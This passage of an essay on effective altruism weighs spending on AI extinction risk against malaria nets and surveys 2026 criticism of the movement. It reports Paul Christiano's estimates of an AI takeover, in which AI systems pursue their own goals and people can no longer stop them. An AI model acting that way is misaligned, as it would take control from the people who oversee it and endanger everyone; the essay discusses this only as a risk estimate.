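Emba's complaint about the ranking of causes has to be judged on grounds other than the FTX scandal. Longtermists can reply, as Yglesias did, that protecting the present generation is reason enough to put preventing extinction first. For a donor who counts only the eight billion people now alive, spending $10 million on existential risk is better than spending it on nets if it cuts the chance of everyone dying by more than one in four million. How hard that is depends partly on the size of the risk. The money would have to remove one part in 4,000 of a 0.1 percent risk, but only one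 part in 400,000 of a 10 percent risk.

Some well-placed people now give figures at the high end or above. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, helped develop the technique of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers. In Toronto in November 2026, he said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Field 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). By takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge and people could no longer stop them. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible (Wells 2026, *Driverless*). A week later, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the risk over the next year was closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent. Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking as a private citizen (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk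 next year at about 10%*).

A takeover might not kill everyone. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die, and that even the survivors would lose control of their future. If a takeover killed a quarter of humanity, the $10 million would have to cut its probability by one in a million to match the nets. That would reduce a one-in-two risk by one part in 500,000.

These figures make the case based on people alive today much stronger than it looked in 2022, but they are one expert's judgement, and donations can't necessarily reduce a large risk. Christiano wants AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft. He thought a pause was reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to one, but it is hard to say how much $10 million would help bring that about.

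If the reply succeeds, Emba's objection applies to fewer cases. It remains as strong as before when the choice between nets and reducing extinction risk depends entirely on whether we count people who do not yet exist. This happens when $10 million cuts the risk of extinction by less than one in four million but more than one in 500 million. At one in 500 million, nets do as much good even if we count a trillion future people.

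Where the cut in risk is larger, how much the reply weakens Emba's objection depends on what she meant. If she thought the longtermists' conclusion so strange that their premises must be mistaken, the reply weakens her objection, because someone with ordinary premises can reach the same conclusion. If she feared that people in need now would go without help, the reply does much less to reassure her, because a child who doesn't get a net is no safer if the donor was worried about people alive today.

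### The dispute over AI in 2026

By late 2026, effective altruism's opponents were attacking it mainly over AI. In September, senior figures in the Trump administration began to criticise the movement by name, as Scribner (2026) reported in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*. An AFP report published by eNCA, *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), quotes a White House memo accusing effective altruists of preferring to save "shrimp over families". The presidential adviser David Sacks called organisations tied to the movement part of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that wants tougher regulation. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, reports that critics of the administration called these attacks a distraction from growing public concern about AI.

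Other critics think the movement is too friendly to the AI industry. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that it has grown too close to AI companies and too open to handing the future over to AI. Karnofsky, one of the leaders TIME's sources say they warned, now works at the AI company Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Her brother Dario, Anthropic's chief executive, was a key figure in the movement's early days but now distances himself from it. Émile Torres, in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (2026), lists Bankman-Fried first among the movement's failings and warns that Anthropic's stock market listing will bring the movement billions of dollars more, which renews the old complaint about dependence on rich donors, this time over AI money instead of crypto money.

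The movement's defenders mostly point to its work on global health. The philosopher Peter Singer, in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it* (2026), writes that donors have directed $1.4 billion through GiveWell to charities expected to save over 340,000 lives, or about $4,100 a life. Olvera (2026), in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, says that many members, even some who work on AI safety, do not believe that AI will kill everyone. This weakens the argument that spending on AI is justified by the benefit to people alive today, though it may make the movement sound more reasonable. The smaller the risk, the more the case for that spending depends on future people, and the more Emba's objection applies.

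Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP that AI safety now gets the most emphasis but that global health and development has received much more money for many years. If he is right, the movement as a whole has avoided the neglect that Emba may have feared, whatever individual longtermists have done with their own donations. But Robinson was describing past giving, and the money Torres expects from Anthropic's listing could change the balance.
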